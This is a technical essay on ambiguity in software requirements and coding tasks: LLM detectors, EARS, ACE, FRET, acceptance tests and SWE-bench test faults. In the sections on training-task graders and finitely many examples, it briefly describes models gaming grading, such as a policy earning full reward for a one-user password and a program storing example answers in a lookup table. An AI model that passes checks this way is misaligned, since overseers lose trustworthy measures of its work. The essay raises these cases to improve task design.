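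Nair and Anish tested this on two American road-transport specifications with 288 requirements, of which experts had marked 76 as ambiguous. The best of four small models, GPT-4o-mini, correctly classified 75% of the requirements in one document and 80% in the other. Calling every requirement clear would be correct about 74% of the time but would find no ambiguities. Averaged over the clear and ambiguous classes, the method's recall was about 75%, compared with 50% for a detector that always gives the same answer. The method therefore detects some ambiguity, but the experts had seen readings suggested by GPT-4 before they marked the requirements, which may have moved their judgments closer to a model's.

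The method can fail at several steps. The model listed no ambiguous term in a requirement about the "severity" of potholes, so the requirement passed immediately. The phrase "data submission errors" passed because the retrieved passages were all vague in a similar way. The larger collections also seem to include the pages of the smaller ones, so the same passage could appear in all three and make the imaginary readers agree perfectly. Similar Wikipedia passages are at best indirect evidence that real engineers and managers understand a sentence the same way.

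### Translating a requirement into logic several times

VERIMED compares meanings more strictly. This is the system described in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, which flagged 12 of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine. It starts from a fixed list of 85 variables, such as whether the alarm is on and how much fluid the machine has delivered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translates each requirement into logic five times using these variables. For example, a rule that the alarm must sound if a bolus (a single dose of fluid) is active and the volume exceeds 400 mL becomes

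(bolus ∧ volume > 400) → alarm.

A solver, which is a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then compares every two translations a and b. It tries to satisfy

C ∧ a ∧ ¬b and C ∧ b ∧ ¬a,

where C holds background facts, such as that a flow rate cannot be negative. If neither formula has a solution, the two translations allow exactly the same situations. If one does, the solver returns a situation that one translation allows and the other forbids. For a temperature that must be "within 33 to 40°C", that situation might be a temperature of exactly 33°C. An author can decide whether 33°C is acceptable without reading any logic, which makes this output more useful than a bare warning.

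However, the list of variables can hide an ambiguity before the comparison starts. If someone applied VERIMED to the pump rule and the list had one variable called "water level", all five translations would use it, and the difference between the mean level and the minimum would not appear. The formulas also describe one moment at a time, so they can only approximate a requirement that a pump stops and stays stopped.

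The reported results are also hard to interpret. Nobody compared the 12 flagged requirements with human judgments, so the detector's precision and recall are unknown. The paper also lists 14 different translations for one requirement, which is impossible with five samples unless the count includes several formulas from the same answer.

### When every sample agrees on the wrong reading

VERIMED and many similar tools assume that an ambiguous text will make a model's answers vary. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this assumption with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They sampled ten programs for each task and grouped those that gave the same outputs. One task asked for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude's programs always returned the largest number, but the task's tests required the largest integer.

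Other researchers had made versions of the MBPP benchmark whose tasks were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. On 23% to 55% of the tasks in these versions, all ten programs behaved alike and were wrong. On the original tasks, the figure was usually 10% or 11%. Some of the altered tasks had lost details that no reader could guess, but the detector still gave no warning when all ten programs agreed.

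Small samples make the problem worse. If k samples all agree, then with 95% confidence the chance that the next one will differ is at most

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

ε is 26% for ten samples and 45% for five, the number VERIMED uses. All five translations could therefore match even if the model would give a different reading in a third of its answers. Reducing ε to 1% takes about 300 samples, and even those can reveal only readings that the model sometimes gives.

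Asking questions whenever the sampled programs differed helped only partly. Richter and Papadakis simulated a user who knew the intended behavior and answered GPT-4.1-mini's questions about ambiguous MBPP tasks. The model's success rate rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with about 76% on the original text. By the end, its programs agreed on every task, but on 48.7% of the tasks they agreed on a wrong answer. The model based its questions on differences between its programs, so if they all shared a basic misunderstanding and differed only in some edge case, it asked about the edge case.

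### Fluent rewrites of the wrong reading

A model can also propose a clearer sentence. The system SpecFix, from *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), samples programs, groups them by behavior and changes the text so that the model produces one group more consistently. It measures the spread of the groups by their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of programs in group i. If seven of ten programs follow one reading and three follow another, H is 0.88. A rewrite that leads all ten to the same reading brings it to 0, whichever reading that is. SpecFix therefore uses the examples in a task description, when there are any, to choose the group that the author wants. Without examples, lower entropy mainly favors the reading that was already the most common.

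Two of VERIMED's rewrites made the five translations agree but may have changed what the machine has to do. One requirement was for a pump to deliver a drug "at the set rate or set volume". The rewrite specifies "exactly the set rate" and omits volume. Another requirement limited the backward flow to 400 mL in a separate sentence. The rewrite applies that limit only during the initiation phase and under two further conditions. VERIMED shows the user the final text, but the user sees a single sentence instead of a choice between readings and may not notice what was lost.

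Retrieved knowledge can make a wrong rewrite more convincing. One of the road-transport requirements was for the system to calculate "measures of effectiveness", which in traffic engineering usually means quantities such as delay and travel time. In Nair and Anish's study, a model replaced the phrase with measures of daylight in buildings, with thresholds in lux. The new sentence is far more specific and easier to test, but it is unrelated to roads. For this reason, Nair and Anish require an analyst to approve every rewrite. *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling* (2026) likewise warns that models can make edits that are "linguistically fluent yet weakly justified".

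Asking the user is safer than guessing, but a system can still mistranslate the answer. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses detectors trained on examples of vague and ambiguous requirements, which were right 90.9% of the time on average. When the system finds a problem, it asks the user a question and adds the answer to the requirement before translating it into a formal language. In the paper's example, a signal must "decrease" for 30 seconds after another signal passes a limit. The user says that it should decrease by 0.5 and that the 30 seconds start when the other signal first passes the limit. The translation gets both answers wrong, because the final formula requires the signal to stay below 0.5 and starts the 30 seconds at time zero.

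### Finding the readings of a task statement

A model can help a task writer most by listing the possible readings of the task statement and giving, for each pair of readings, an input on which they would produce different results. For the customer-list task, the list might include "same email address" and "same name and email address", with two records for a married couple who share an email address as the test input. The writer can then choose a reading, rewrite the statement and run the grader on that input. Unlike automatic repair, this leaves the choice of reading to the writer, and a false alarm only adds one more line to read.

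Sampling programs to check a task for ambiguity is cheap compared with the task itself. Richter and Papadakis paid $13.04 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write ten programs for each of 378 small tasks, or about three and a half cents per task. Even 300 programs per task would have cost about a dollar, while a training task typically costs at least $200. Complete attempts at a long task would cost far more, but a model can list possible readings of the task without completing it.

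Such a check can find gaps even in carefully written prompts. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, found underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark whose creators had written the prompts from scratch and reviewed them. The audit counted a requirement as ambiguous if the prompt did not state it and most of the models that had passed the task left it out. In one case, adding an example and one sentence defining when a text log counts as "following" its end removed the ambiguity.

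The main danger is that the detector and the policy may come from the same model family. Suppose both assume that duplicates must match in name and email address. The detector's samples agree, so the author gets no warning. If the tests require a match by email alone, every attempt fails, and the author can at least see from the zero pass rate that something is wrong. But if a related model also wrote the tests, they may enforce the same assumption. Competent attempts then pass even though the author wanted something else, and the scores don't reveal the mismatch. A detector from another developer gives some protection, though probably less than it seems, since the nine models in Kohli's study were worth only about two independent votes.

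## Sentence templates and controlled languages

Besides checking finished sentences for ambiguity with word lists and language models, writers can avoid some of it by using only certain kinds of sentence. The loosest restriction is a template, which fixes the order of the clauses and leaves blanks for the content. A controlled natural language is stricter. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015) defines it as a constructed language that is based on one natural language, restricts its words, grammar or meanings, and keeps most of its natural properties.

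### The five EARS patterns

In 2009, engineers at Rolls-Royce published a set of templates that they had developed while working on aircraft engine controls. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, divide a requirement into preconditions, a trigger, the name of the system and its response, in that order. The preconditions and the trigger are optional. These invented examples concern the pharmacy program:

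| Kind of behavior | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The *system* shall *response* | The program shall encrypt patient records. |
| Event-driven | When *trigger*, the *system* shall *response* | When the pharmacist opens a record, the program shall list the patient's drugs. |
| State-driven | While *state*, the *system* shall *response* | While the network is down, the program shall display a red banner. |
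| Optional feature | Where *feature*, the *system* shall *response* | Where the pharmacy has a label printer, the program shall print dosage labels. |
| Unwanted | If *trigger*, then the *system* shall *response* | If a record fails to load, then the program shall alert the pharmacist. |

"When" introduces an event, and "while" introduces a state that lasts, so a banner that must be red while the network is down has to stay up until the network returns. "If … then" works like "when" but is only for unwanted events, such as failures. Mavin and colleagues gave these a separate pattern because, in their experience, early requirements often leave them out.

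Writers can combine the patterns, which matters when one event needs different responses in different states. An aircraft's thrust reverser helps it slow down after landing, but using it in the air could be catastrophic. One EARS requirement is that while the aircraft is on the ground, when the pilot commands reverse thrust, the control system shall enable the reverser. Another is that while the aircraft is in flight, if the pilot commands reverse thrust, then the control system shall block the reverser.

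Mavin and colleagues specify that the system must respond if and only if the preconditions and trigger are true. This does not settle the disagreement over "if" that Fischbach and colleagues found among practitioners, because a response that is not required may still be allowed. A program that alerts the pharmacist all day satisfies the last example in the table unless another sentence forbids false alerts.

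### A muddled requirement rewritten

Suppose that a hospital asks for this: "The program shall show warnings about serious drug interactions and log them when the pharmacist enters a prescription, except in emergency mode." An EARS version could be:

1. While emergency mode is off, when the pharmacist enters a prescription, the program shall show warnings about serious drug interactions.
2. When the pharmacist enters a prescription, the program shall log serious drug interactions.

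| Problem in the original | In the EARS version |
|---|---|
| "When the pharmacist enters a prescription" could apply to both actions or only to logging | Gone, because each action has its own trigger |
| "Except in emergency mode" could suspend the warnings, the log or both | Gone, because each action has its own preconditions |
| "Them" could mean the warnings or the interactions | Gone, but only because the writer repeated the noun |
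| "Enters" could mean before or after saving | Still there |
| "Serious" is vague | Still there |
| Nothing says what to do if the interaction data is unavailable | Still there, unless the writer thinks of adding an "if … then" requirement |

The template removed the first two ambiguities by giving each clause a fixed place. But to fill those places, the writer had to decide what the hospital wanted. If the hospital did not want a log in emergencies, the second sentence now clearly states the wrong requirement.

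Splitting a sentence can also remove information. In *Can Rules of Inferences Resolve Coordination Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements Specification?*, Tjong and Berry give the example of a program that places a message in an outbox "and" marks it as queued. If each action becomes its own requirement, their order is lost. Tjong had earlier proposed sentence patterns based on rules of logic to resolve ambiguity in "and" and "or". She and Berry concluded in 2008 that such patterns cannot do this, because often only the customer knows which meaning is right.

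### The aircraft engine rules

Mavin and colleagues tried EARS on the part of a European certification standard that covers engine control systems. The text had grown over many years, and its long paragraphs mixed requirements with design advice. A group of engineers, including the company's expert on the standard, extracted 36 requirements and rewrote them as 47. The average length fell from 36.9 words to 25.6. The total fell only from about 1,330 words to about 1,200, so the main change was that each requirement covered less.

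The engineers also counted eight kinds of problem before and after. Complexity, omissions, duplication, untestable requirements and premature design decisions fell to zero. Ambiguity, vagueness and wordiness fell substantially but did not disappear. Mavin and colleagues show these results on a logarithmic chart without giving the counts, and warn that they have no evidence that they found every missing requirement.

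This is weak evidence for the templates themselves. The engineers developed EARS on the same 36 requirements and changed the templates when a requirement did not fit. They also asked safety and airworthiness specialists what the standard meant, which would have removed many ambiguities whatever sentence pattern they used.

Some of the published rewrites still have problems. In one, the system "shall not cause unacceptable thrust or power oscillations", which nobody can test without knowing what is unacceptable. Another rewrite applies to every change of control mode, although the original covered only changes that result from a fault. The specialists may have wanted the broader rule, but readers can't tell from the new sentence that anything changed.

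### Attempto Controlled English

EARS doesn't restrict the wording inside each clause. Attempto Controlled English (ACE), from the University of Zurich, restricts the whole sentence so that a program can translate it into first-order logic, the notation with ∀ and ∃ used earlier. According to Kuhn, its developers first presented it in 1996 as a language for software specifications and later focused on representing knowledge for computers.

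ACE has a fixed set of function words, such as "every" and "if", while users supply the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as slides from Attempto (2008) explain. Its grammar excludes many ambiguous constructions. When an allowed sentence would still have several readings in English, a rule selects one. Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules* include these:

| Source of ambiguity | Rule |
|---|---|
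| Attachment | A phrase such as "with a code" modifies the verb, not the nearest noun. |
| "And" with "or" | "And" binds more tightly than "or", but a comma before "and" reverses this. |
| Pronouns | "It" refers to the most recent available noun phrase that agrees in gender and number and is not the subject of the same verb. |
| Scope | "Every" or "a" covers the text from its own position to the end of the sentence. |
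| Plurals | "Two girls lift a table" means that they lift it together. Separate lifting needs "each of two girls". |

The rules can be applied in order to "Every customer enters a card with a code." "Every" comes first, so the rest of the sentence is within its scope, and different customers may enter different cards. "With a code" modifies "enters". The translation is

∀x (Customer(x) → ∃y ∃z ∃e (Card(y) ∧ Code(z) ∧ Enters(e, x, y) ∧ With(e, z))),

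where e is the act of entering. The last part, With(e, z), connects the code to that act. If the code belonged to the card, the formula would have With(y, z) instead.

The rule for "and" and "or" also determines the meaning of the earlier requirement about aircraft that are non-friendly (N) and have an unknown mission (U) or could enter restricted airspace (R). The requirement means (N ∧ U) ∨ R without a comma, and N ∧ (U ∨ R) with a comma before "and".

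### A reading the author did not choose

According to Attempto's rules, each ACE sentence has one meaning, but "if interpreted in full English, an ACE sentence can have many meanings". An author who has not learned the rules will probably intend the English meaning. The bank that wrote about "a card with a code" may have meant a code stored on the card, which in ACE is written "a card that carries a code".

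One wrong small word can make a requirement much weaker than intended. In Attempto Controlled English (ACE), "A user has a password" means that at least one user has a password. A system with a thousand users would satisfy it even if only one of them had a password. A writer who means that all users have passwords should write "Every user has a password".

The pronoun rule can also produce a meaning most people would reject. In the earlier example "The server matches the invoices to the orders and archives them", most of the judges thought that the server archives the invoices. The ACE rule makes "them" refer to the orders, because they come last.

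A trained author can avoid all these mistakes, but ACE makes them harder for an untrained author to notice, because the program accepts the sentence and produces a valid formula. The rules also cannot define the words that authors supply. If an author writes "enters a prescription", the formula contains a relation called "enters" but doesn't specify whether this happens before or after saving.

### Between a template and a formula

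Kuhn classified 100 controlled languages based on English by their precision, expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Precision is how fully a reader can get the meaning from the text alone. Kuhn did not classify EARS or FRETish, a NASA language, so their classes here are inferences from the definitions.

| Language | Precision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 1 | Most complex sentences are ambiguous without context |
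| EARS | Probably 2 | The order of clauses is fixed, but the wording is free |
| ACE | 4 | A program can translate every sentence, but some conclusions need outside information |
| FRETish | Probably 5 | Each sentence corresponds to a fully defined formula |
| Propositional logic | 5 | The symbols alone determine the meaning |

More precise languages tended to be less natural (rank correlation −0.67) and less expressive (−0.66). Kuhn stresses that the scale describes languages and does not rank their usefulness.

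FRETish looks like a compromise between EARS and logic, although it is as precise as a formal language. It belongs to FRET, a requirements tool that Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, describe. A sentence has up to six parts: the scope, the condition, the component, "shall", the timing and the response. One example is "Autopilot shall always satisfy (limits & autopilot) => pullup". It requires the aircraft to pull up whenever it exceeds its sensor limits under autopilot. FRET translates this into

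G((limits ∧ autopilot) → pullup),

where G means "at every moment from now on".

The timing part of a FRETish requirement can specify how soon the program must respond, which EARS leaves open. For example, "When the pharmacist enters a prescription, the program shall show a warning" sets no deadline. FRETish has words such as "immediately", but if the author leaves the timing out, it defaults to "eventually", so a warning a week later would still meet the requirement.

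To help authors notice such surprises, FRET displays an explanation in English, a diagram and an interactive simulation. The author can change the inputs and see when the system would meet the requirement. Giannakopoulou and colleagues report that new users needed help with the finer points of meaning, but learned quickly because their requirements followed recurring patterns.

*Formalizing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET* shows why timing matters. An autopilot requirement from Lockheed Martin said that exceeding the sensor limits "shall latch an autopilot pullup" when the autopilot is in control. Mavridou found three interpretations, and the existing model of the autopilot satisfied none of them. After examining cases in which the model failed, she arrived at a version she calls "very different from the initial requirement", in which the pull-up comes one step later and the autopilot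 is still in control at that point. Formalizing the requirement showed that it conflicted with the model, but not which of the two was wrong.

### What happens to ambiguities during formalization

An author who writes a formal requirement from scratch knows what it should mean, but often an engineer translates someone else's text and may misread it without noticing. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Defect Detection Capabilities of Requirements Specification Languages*, Kamsties, von Knethen and colleagues tracked what happened to each ambiguity during such a translation.

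Teams of two or three students at two German universities received a nine-page description of a virtual pet. It listed 42 requirements and contained 38 known ambiguities, 13 cases of missing information and 6 conflicts. Each team spent at least 100 hours turning the description into a model in a different specification language, such as UML, and most of the tools could run the finished model. At Kaiserslautern, the teams could report problems to the document's author, who played the customer and answered them. The table shows their average results.

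| What happened | Ambiguities | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| The team reported it | 14% | 39% |
| The team resolved it correctly without asking | 57% | 16% |
| The team turned it into a different error | 20% | 4% |
| It remained in the model | 9% | 21% |

(Some averages leave out a team, and some missing information was outside the scope of a model.)

Formal languages helped the students notice gaps, because a model with a missing response is visibly incomplete. A misread sentence leaves no gap.

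In Munich, a tighter schedule meant that the teams had no customer to ask until the end. They misread 37% of the ambiguities. Every Munich team misread at least 12, and no Kaiserslautern team misread more than 8. Kamsties and colleagues call the difference significant, but the printed p-value is 0.49543, probably a misprint for about 0.0495. With three teams on each side, an exact test cannot give a two-sided p-value below

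2/20 = 0.1,

even when the groups do not overlap at all. The universities also used different languages. The result therefore fits the idea that access to the customer prevents misreadings, but does not establish it. (The 20% and 37% also appear to be the figures quoted earlier for ambiguous pronouns. In this experiment they cover every kind of ambiguity.)

Kamsties and colleagues recommend inspecting the original text for ambiguities before anyone formalizes it, and involving the customer during the work.

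### EARS in specifications for coding agents

EARS has recently been used in spec-driven development, in which a coding agent works from a written specification that developers keep alongside the code. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, writes requirements in the form "WHEN [condition/event] THE SYSTEM SHALL [expected behavior]". This form merges events and ongoing conditions, which EARS separates. As a result, "WHEN the network is down" could call for either one message when the connection fails or a banner that stays up until the connection returns.

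Kiro's *Feature specs* page goes too far in describing requirements in this form as "unambiguous and easy to understand", as the pharmacy example shows. The agent also writes the requirements itself from the user's prompt, according to Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*. Like the students in Kaiserslautern and Munich, it may settle an ambiguity while filling in the template. The user can catch a wrong guess by reading the requirements, but may not read them. One participant in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) said that "nobody will be interested in reading all the things that agents created".

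There is little evidence that EARS improves code. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) lists the lack of adequate benchmarks among the open problems of spec-driven development. The *EPIC* study found that projects with better specifications had fewer bugs per thousand lines of code, but the correlation was weak (ρ = −0.183) and may exist because careful teams write both better specifications and better code.

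In the most relevant experiment, which tested other templates, 72 people wrote a small Python program with ChatGPT-4o (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026, *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*). A third went straight to prompting. Another third first filled in a light template with inputs, outputs, constraints and Given-When-Then criteria, which describe a starting situation, an event and the expected result. The rest first filled in a longer template that also covered edge cases, forbidden behavior, invariants (properties that must always hold) and rules for breaking ties.

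Compared with no template, the light one reduced failures on hidden tests by 8.7% and the longer one by 47.2%. Part of the larger reduction follows from the study's design, because Onagh and Nayebi classified their hidden tests under headings such as edge cases and tie-breaking, which the longer template prompted people to consider. Some tests also enforced plausible rules that were not in the task description. Still, the light template, which is closer to EARS, helped much less than asking for specific missing details.

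Pereira (2026), in *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, compared form and content more directly. GPT-5.4 received the same detailed quality requirements, such as readability, either as a paragraph or as structured data, and the format made a negligible difference to correctness. However, the model already solved about 93% of the tasks with a one-line requirement, which left little room for improvement. The paragraph was also clear, so a template had less to improve than it would in a muddled one.

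### Templates for training tasks

A template can help the author of a training task notice a missing trigger or condition, but it would not have fixed the customer-list task. "When the script exports the customer list, the script shall include each customer only once" is valid EARS, but it does not specify whether two people with the same email address are one customer or, if they are, which record to keep.

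EARS sentences also help check the grader, since each "when" suggests two tests. For "When an exported file is 30 days old, the script shall delete the file", one test should contain a file that has reached 30 days and another a newer file. If the grader has only the first test, a script that deletes every file passes. Because an EARS sentence does not forbid the response at other times, the author should also state that newer files must remain.

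A stricter language could remove the gap between a task's statement and its grader. FRET can generate code that checks a system against a FRETish requirement, and a task builder could use similar code as a grader. The statement and the grader would then agree by construction, but both would contain any misunderstanding the author had. If an author wrote "A user has a password" in ACE and generated the tests from it, a policy that set a password for one user and left the others without one would earn the full reward.

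Training a model only on templated statements might also prepare it poorly for ordinary requests. This is conjecture, as none of the studies above trained a model on such statements. Ordinary users leave out conditions and rely on context, and a model that always receives complete, orderly statements during training gets little practice in working out what users mean. But a language model has seen a vast amount of ordinary writing before reinforcement learning begins, so it may not lose much of that ability.

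An author can avoid the risk by drafting the requirements in EARS and keeping that version private for reviewing the tests. The policy would receive a statement in ordinary language that contains every fact the grader checks.

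## Acceptance criteria, examples and tests as specifications

A sentence template puts clauses in order but leaves words such as "duplicate" undefined. Agile teams, which build software in short cycles and show each result to the customer, accept that the written sentence will be imprecise. They discuss it with the customer and then write down concrete checks for deciding when the work is finished.

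### Stories, scenarios and examples

Agile teams call the loose sentence a user story, usually written as "As a [role], I want [feature] so that [benefit]". Its acceptance criteria are the conditions the finished work must meet for the customer to accept it. *Awesome Acceptance Testing* (2008) notes that Mike Cohn, whose book promoted this story format, would call them "conditions of satisfaction". *Creating better acceptance criteria for user stories* (2015), a post on a UK government technology blog, advises leaving technical details and the choice of solution out of the criteria.

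Teams using behavior-driven development write acceptance criteria as scenarios, each with a context (Given), an event (When) and an outcome (Then). Dan North's article *What's in a Story?* uses a cash machine as its example. Given an account balance of $100, a valid card and enough money in the machine, when the account holder requests $20, then the machine should dispense $20, leave a balance of $80 and return the card.

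North expects the story to come out of a conversation. An analyst and a stakeholder work out what the stakeholder wants, a tester helps decide which scenarios matter, and a programmer estimates the work and suggests alternatives. Because the story names a role, the team knows whom to ask. Naming the benefit can also reveal that the feature would not deliver it. North says that once everyone uses Given, When and Then, "a world of ambiguity falls away", because people notice context they had only assumed. North bases this on project experience and gives no measurements.

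Gojko Adzic calls a similar practice specification by example. *Key benefits*, the first chapter of Adzic's book on the practice, explains that the book is based on interviews with 30 teams that had carried out about 50 projects. The teams started from a business goal, agreed on key examples with the customer, and automated those examples as tests without changing their wording. In *Are tools necessary for acceptance testing or are they just evil* (2010), Adzic adds that such tests stay current because somebody has to update them before they will pass, while other documentation quickly goes out of date. *Key benefits* presents 18 teams that benefited greatly, so it cannot show how often the practice fails to help.

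Practitioners disagree about whether acceptance tests replace written requirements. According to the Agile Alliance, some teams use the tests as their only formal statement of the requirements, and others use them alongside written documents. LeSS's *Specification by Example*, a guide to large agile projects, quotes the stronger view that "At the limit, tests and requirements are equivalent".

### One story, three examples

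Suppose that the owner of the shop in the customer-list task writes this story: "As the shop's owner, I want duplicate customers removed from the export so that nobody gets two vouchers." The programmer could ask her what "duplicate" means, but she would probably answer "the same customer twice". Asking about particular records works better:

| Records | What the owner wants | Reading it rules out |
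|---|---|---|
| Ann Lee and Tom Lee, with the same email address and phone number | Keep both, because they are a couple | Duplicates have the same email address |
| Ann Lee twice, with the same phone number but different email addresses | Keep the newer record, because Ann changed her address | Duplicates have the same name and email address |
| Ann Lee twice, with different email addresses and phone numbers | Keep both, because the town has two Ann Lees | Duplicates have the same name |

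The hidden test in the earlier training task required the opposite answer for such a couple. If its author had asked the shop's owner about this case before writing the test, they would have found the mistake within a minute.

The team can now turn each example into a scenario. This one covers the changed email address:

```
Scenario: A customer has changed her email address
  Given these customer records:
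    | name    | email            | phone    | updated |
    | Ann Lee | lees@example.com | 555-0101 | 2024    |
    | Ann Lee | ann@example.com  | 555-0101 | 2026    |
  When the owner exports the customer list
  Then the export contains only:
    | name    | email            | phone    |
    | Ann Lee | ann@example.com  | 555-0101 |
```

A programmer makes the scenario executable by writing a little code for each step. The code loads the records, runs the export and compares the result with the expected table. The owner can check the scenario without reading the code.

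The owner wants the newer record kept, but a program that always keeps the last record in the file would also pass this scenario, because the newer record happens to come second.

An example can also be wrong. In one of North's scenarios, an account holds $10, the customer requests $20 and the machine dispenses nothing, but the balance afterwards "should be $20". A human reader sees that $20 must be a slip for $10, but an automated test copied from the scenario would reject every correct program.

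### Do examples help people understand requirements?

Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Talking Tests* using Fit, a tool in which an analyst writes a table of inputs and expected outputs and each row serves as a test. They gave 15 master's students six requirements for a library system, with ambiguities and inconsistencies deliberately added to the text. Each student received three requirements as text alone and three with a Fit table, and answered one question about each. The tables were on paper, so the students couldn't run them.

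| Question | Correct with a table | Correct with text only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 7 |
| 2 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 8 |
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 2 of 7 |
| 4 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| 5 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 7 |
| 6 | 3 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 27 of 45 (60%) | 8 of 45 (18%) |

The odds of a correct answer were about seven times as high with a table:

(27 × 37) / (18 × 8) ≈ 6.9.

Answers took 8 minutes 23 seconds on average with a table and 7 minutes 48 seconds without, a difference that was not significant. The reported p-value for correctness, 0.00008, is too small because it was calculated as if the 90 answers from 15 students were independent. Still, the effect is large, and it comes from four of the six questions. The tables made almost no difference on the other two.

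Question 1 shows how little a single example may settle. The library computes a membership number by adding the day, month and year of birth and subtracting the number of letters in the member's name. If the result is taken, the system subtracts 1. Students had to find the number for Tino D'amico, born on 5 April '93. Ricca and colleagues list two ambiguities, namely whether the year has two digits or four and whether the apostrophe counts as a letter, and give 1991 as the correct answer. With a four-digit year and the apostrophe counted, the sum is

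5 + 4 + 1993 − 11 = 1991.

Without the apostrophe, the result is 1992. But the same rule already assigns 1992 to Filippo Ricca, another member in the question, so the system subtracts 1 and again gets 1991. A student could therefore answer correctly under either reading of the apostrophe.

The experiment shows that students could use the examples in the tables to find facts that the text lacked, such as the date format, and that this took little extra time. It does not show that tables are better than well-written sentences, because no group received a text with those facts added.

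A second experiment used executable tables. In *The Use of Executable FIT Tables to support Maintenance and Evolution Tasks*, Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues (2008) had 13 students modify two small Java programs, one for managing coffee sales and the other for recording exam results. Each student had running Fit tests for one program and only text for the other. One request read "Each five bought boxes one is added as a gift", which leaves open whether boxes from separate orders count together.

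The researchers graded the code with a separate set of tests that someone else had written. Code from students with Fit tables passed about 60% of these tests, and code from students with text alone passed a little over 40% (one-tailed p = 0.03). The time students took differed significantly between the groups on only one of eight tasks. Students with tables were told to make the tables' tests pass, and they did so without neglecting the request itself, since their code also did better on the separate tests, which they had never seen.

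Later work by the same group found limits to the tables' benefits. *Are Fit tables really talking?* (Ricca, Di Penta and colleagues) again reports better code in three experiments, but the benefit depended heavily on the developers' experience. *Guidelines on the use of Fit tables in software maintenance tasks* (Ricca, 2008) draws on eight experiments and concludes that the tables help more when developers are experienced and requirements are complex, and less when programmers work in pairs. *Comparing Traditional and Web specific FIT Tables* (Marchetto and Ricca, 2008), a questionnaire study, found no significant help for web developers, apparently because tables that describe web pages become too complicated.

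### What finitely many examples leave open

Suppose that a specification consists only of examples, which require outputs y₁, …, yₙ for the distinct inputs x₁, …, xₙ. A program f passes if

f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

A program that passes the examples can return anything at all for any other input. If there are M possible inputs and K possible outputs for each, n examples reduce the number of possible behaviors from K^M to K^(M−n). Tests and requirements become equivalent only when the tests cover every input, which is impossible for almost any real program.

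If a rule can decide whether two records belong to one customer only by checking which of the name, email address and phone number match, it has 2³ = 8 combinations of matches and mismatches to handle. It answers "same" or "different" for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The shop's three examples fix three of the eight answers and leave 2⁵ = 32 rules. Some of these are absurd, such as one that treats two records as different customers when all three fields match.

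A human reader never considers most of the 32, because the story and common sense exclude them. For example, a reader can reasonably assume that an additional match never makes two records less likely to belong to the same customer. The couple shared an email address and a phone number but were two people, so under this assumption, records that share only one of these must also belong to different customers. Ann's two records had the same name and phone number and belonged to one person, so records that also share an email address must belong to one person.

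That leaves one open case, where the name and email address match but the phone numbers differ, and so only two possible rules. The story helps here too, because if Ann gets a new phone number and the program keeps both her records, she receives two vouchers, which the owner wanted to prevent. A careful programmer would merge the records or ask.

The examples alone supplied none of this reasoning. A program selected only for passing them could follow any of the 32 rules, or store the three answers in a lookup table, as the compiler in *SpecBench* did.

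Professional tests leave similar gaps. In the *TestJack* text-log task mentioned earlier, the official tests checked the log's initial state only with automatic scrolling on, where both readings of "following" give the same result.

### Tests written for a finished fix

On an agile project, the customer and the team agree on the examples before anyone writes the code. In *Who should write acceptance tests* (2007), Adzic argues that a customer or business analyst must define them, and reports that tests left to developers alone "turn out too technical". Many coding benchmarks for language models rely on tests that developers wrote alone.

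SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a code repository and an issue, which is a bug report or request posted on GitHub. The model writes a patch, a change to the code, without seeing the tests. The tests come from the pull request that originally resolved the issue. Some fail before the fix and pass after it, and others check that the fix didn't break anything else. The developer who wrote them already knew the solution and wanted to confirm that it worked.

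OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the first large attempt to remove bad tasks. Ninety-three developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people on each. At least one reviewer found the description seriously underspecified in 38.3% of the tasks, and at least one found that the tests might reject valid solutions in 61.1%. In one task, a user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test required a deprecation warning with exact wording that developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

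OpenAI discarded every task in which at least one of the three reviewers saw a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, probably including some good ones, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

Even this strict screen missed many faults. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious problems in 59.4%:

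| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions |
| Wide tests, which check behavior the description leaves out | 18.8% | The original fix resolved three issues, and the description covers one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

A "wide" test is strict rather than lenient, because it demands more than the text does. Narrow and wide tests therefore both make the grader narrower than the text, meaning that it rejects solutions the text allows. OpenAI has since renamed wide tests "underspecified prompts", which places the fault in the text. Either label can be right, because an author can fix the mismatch by adding the missing requirement or deleting the test.

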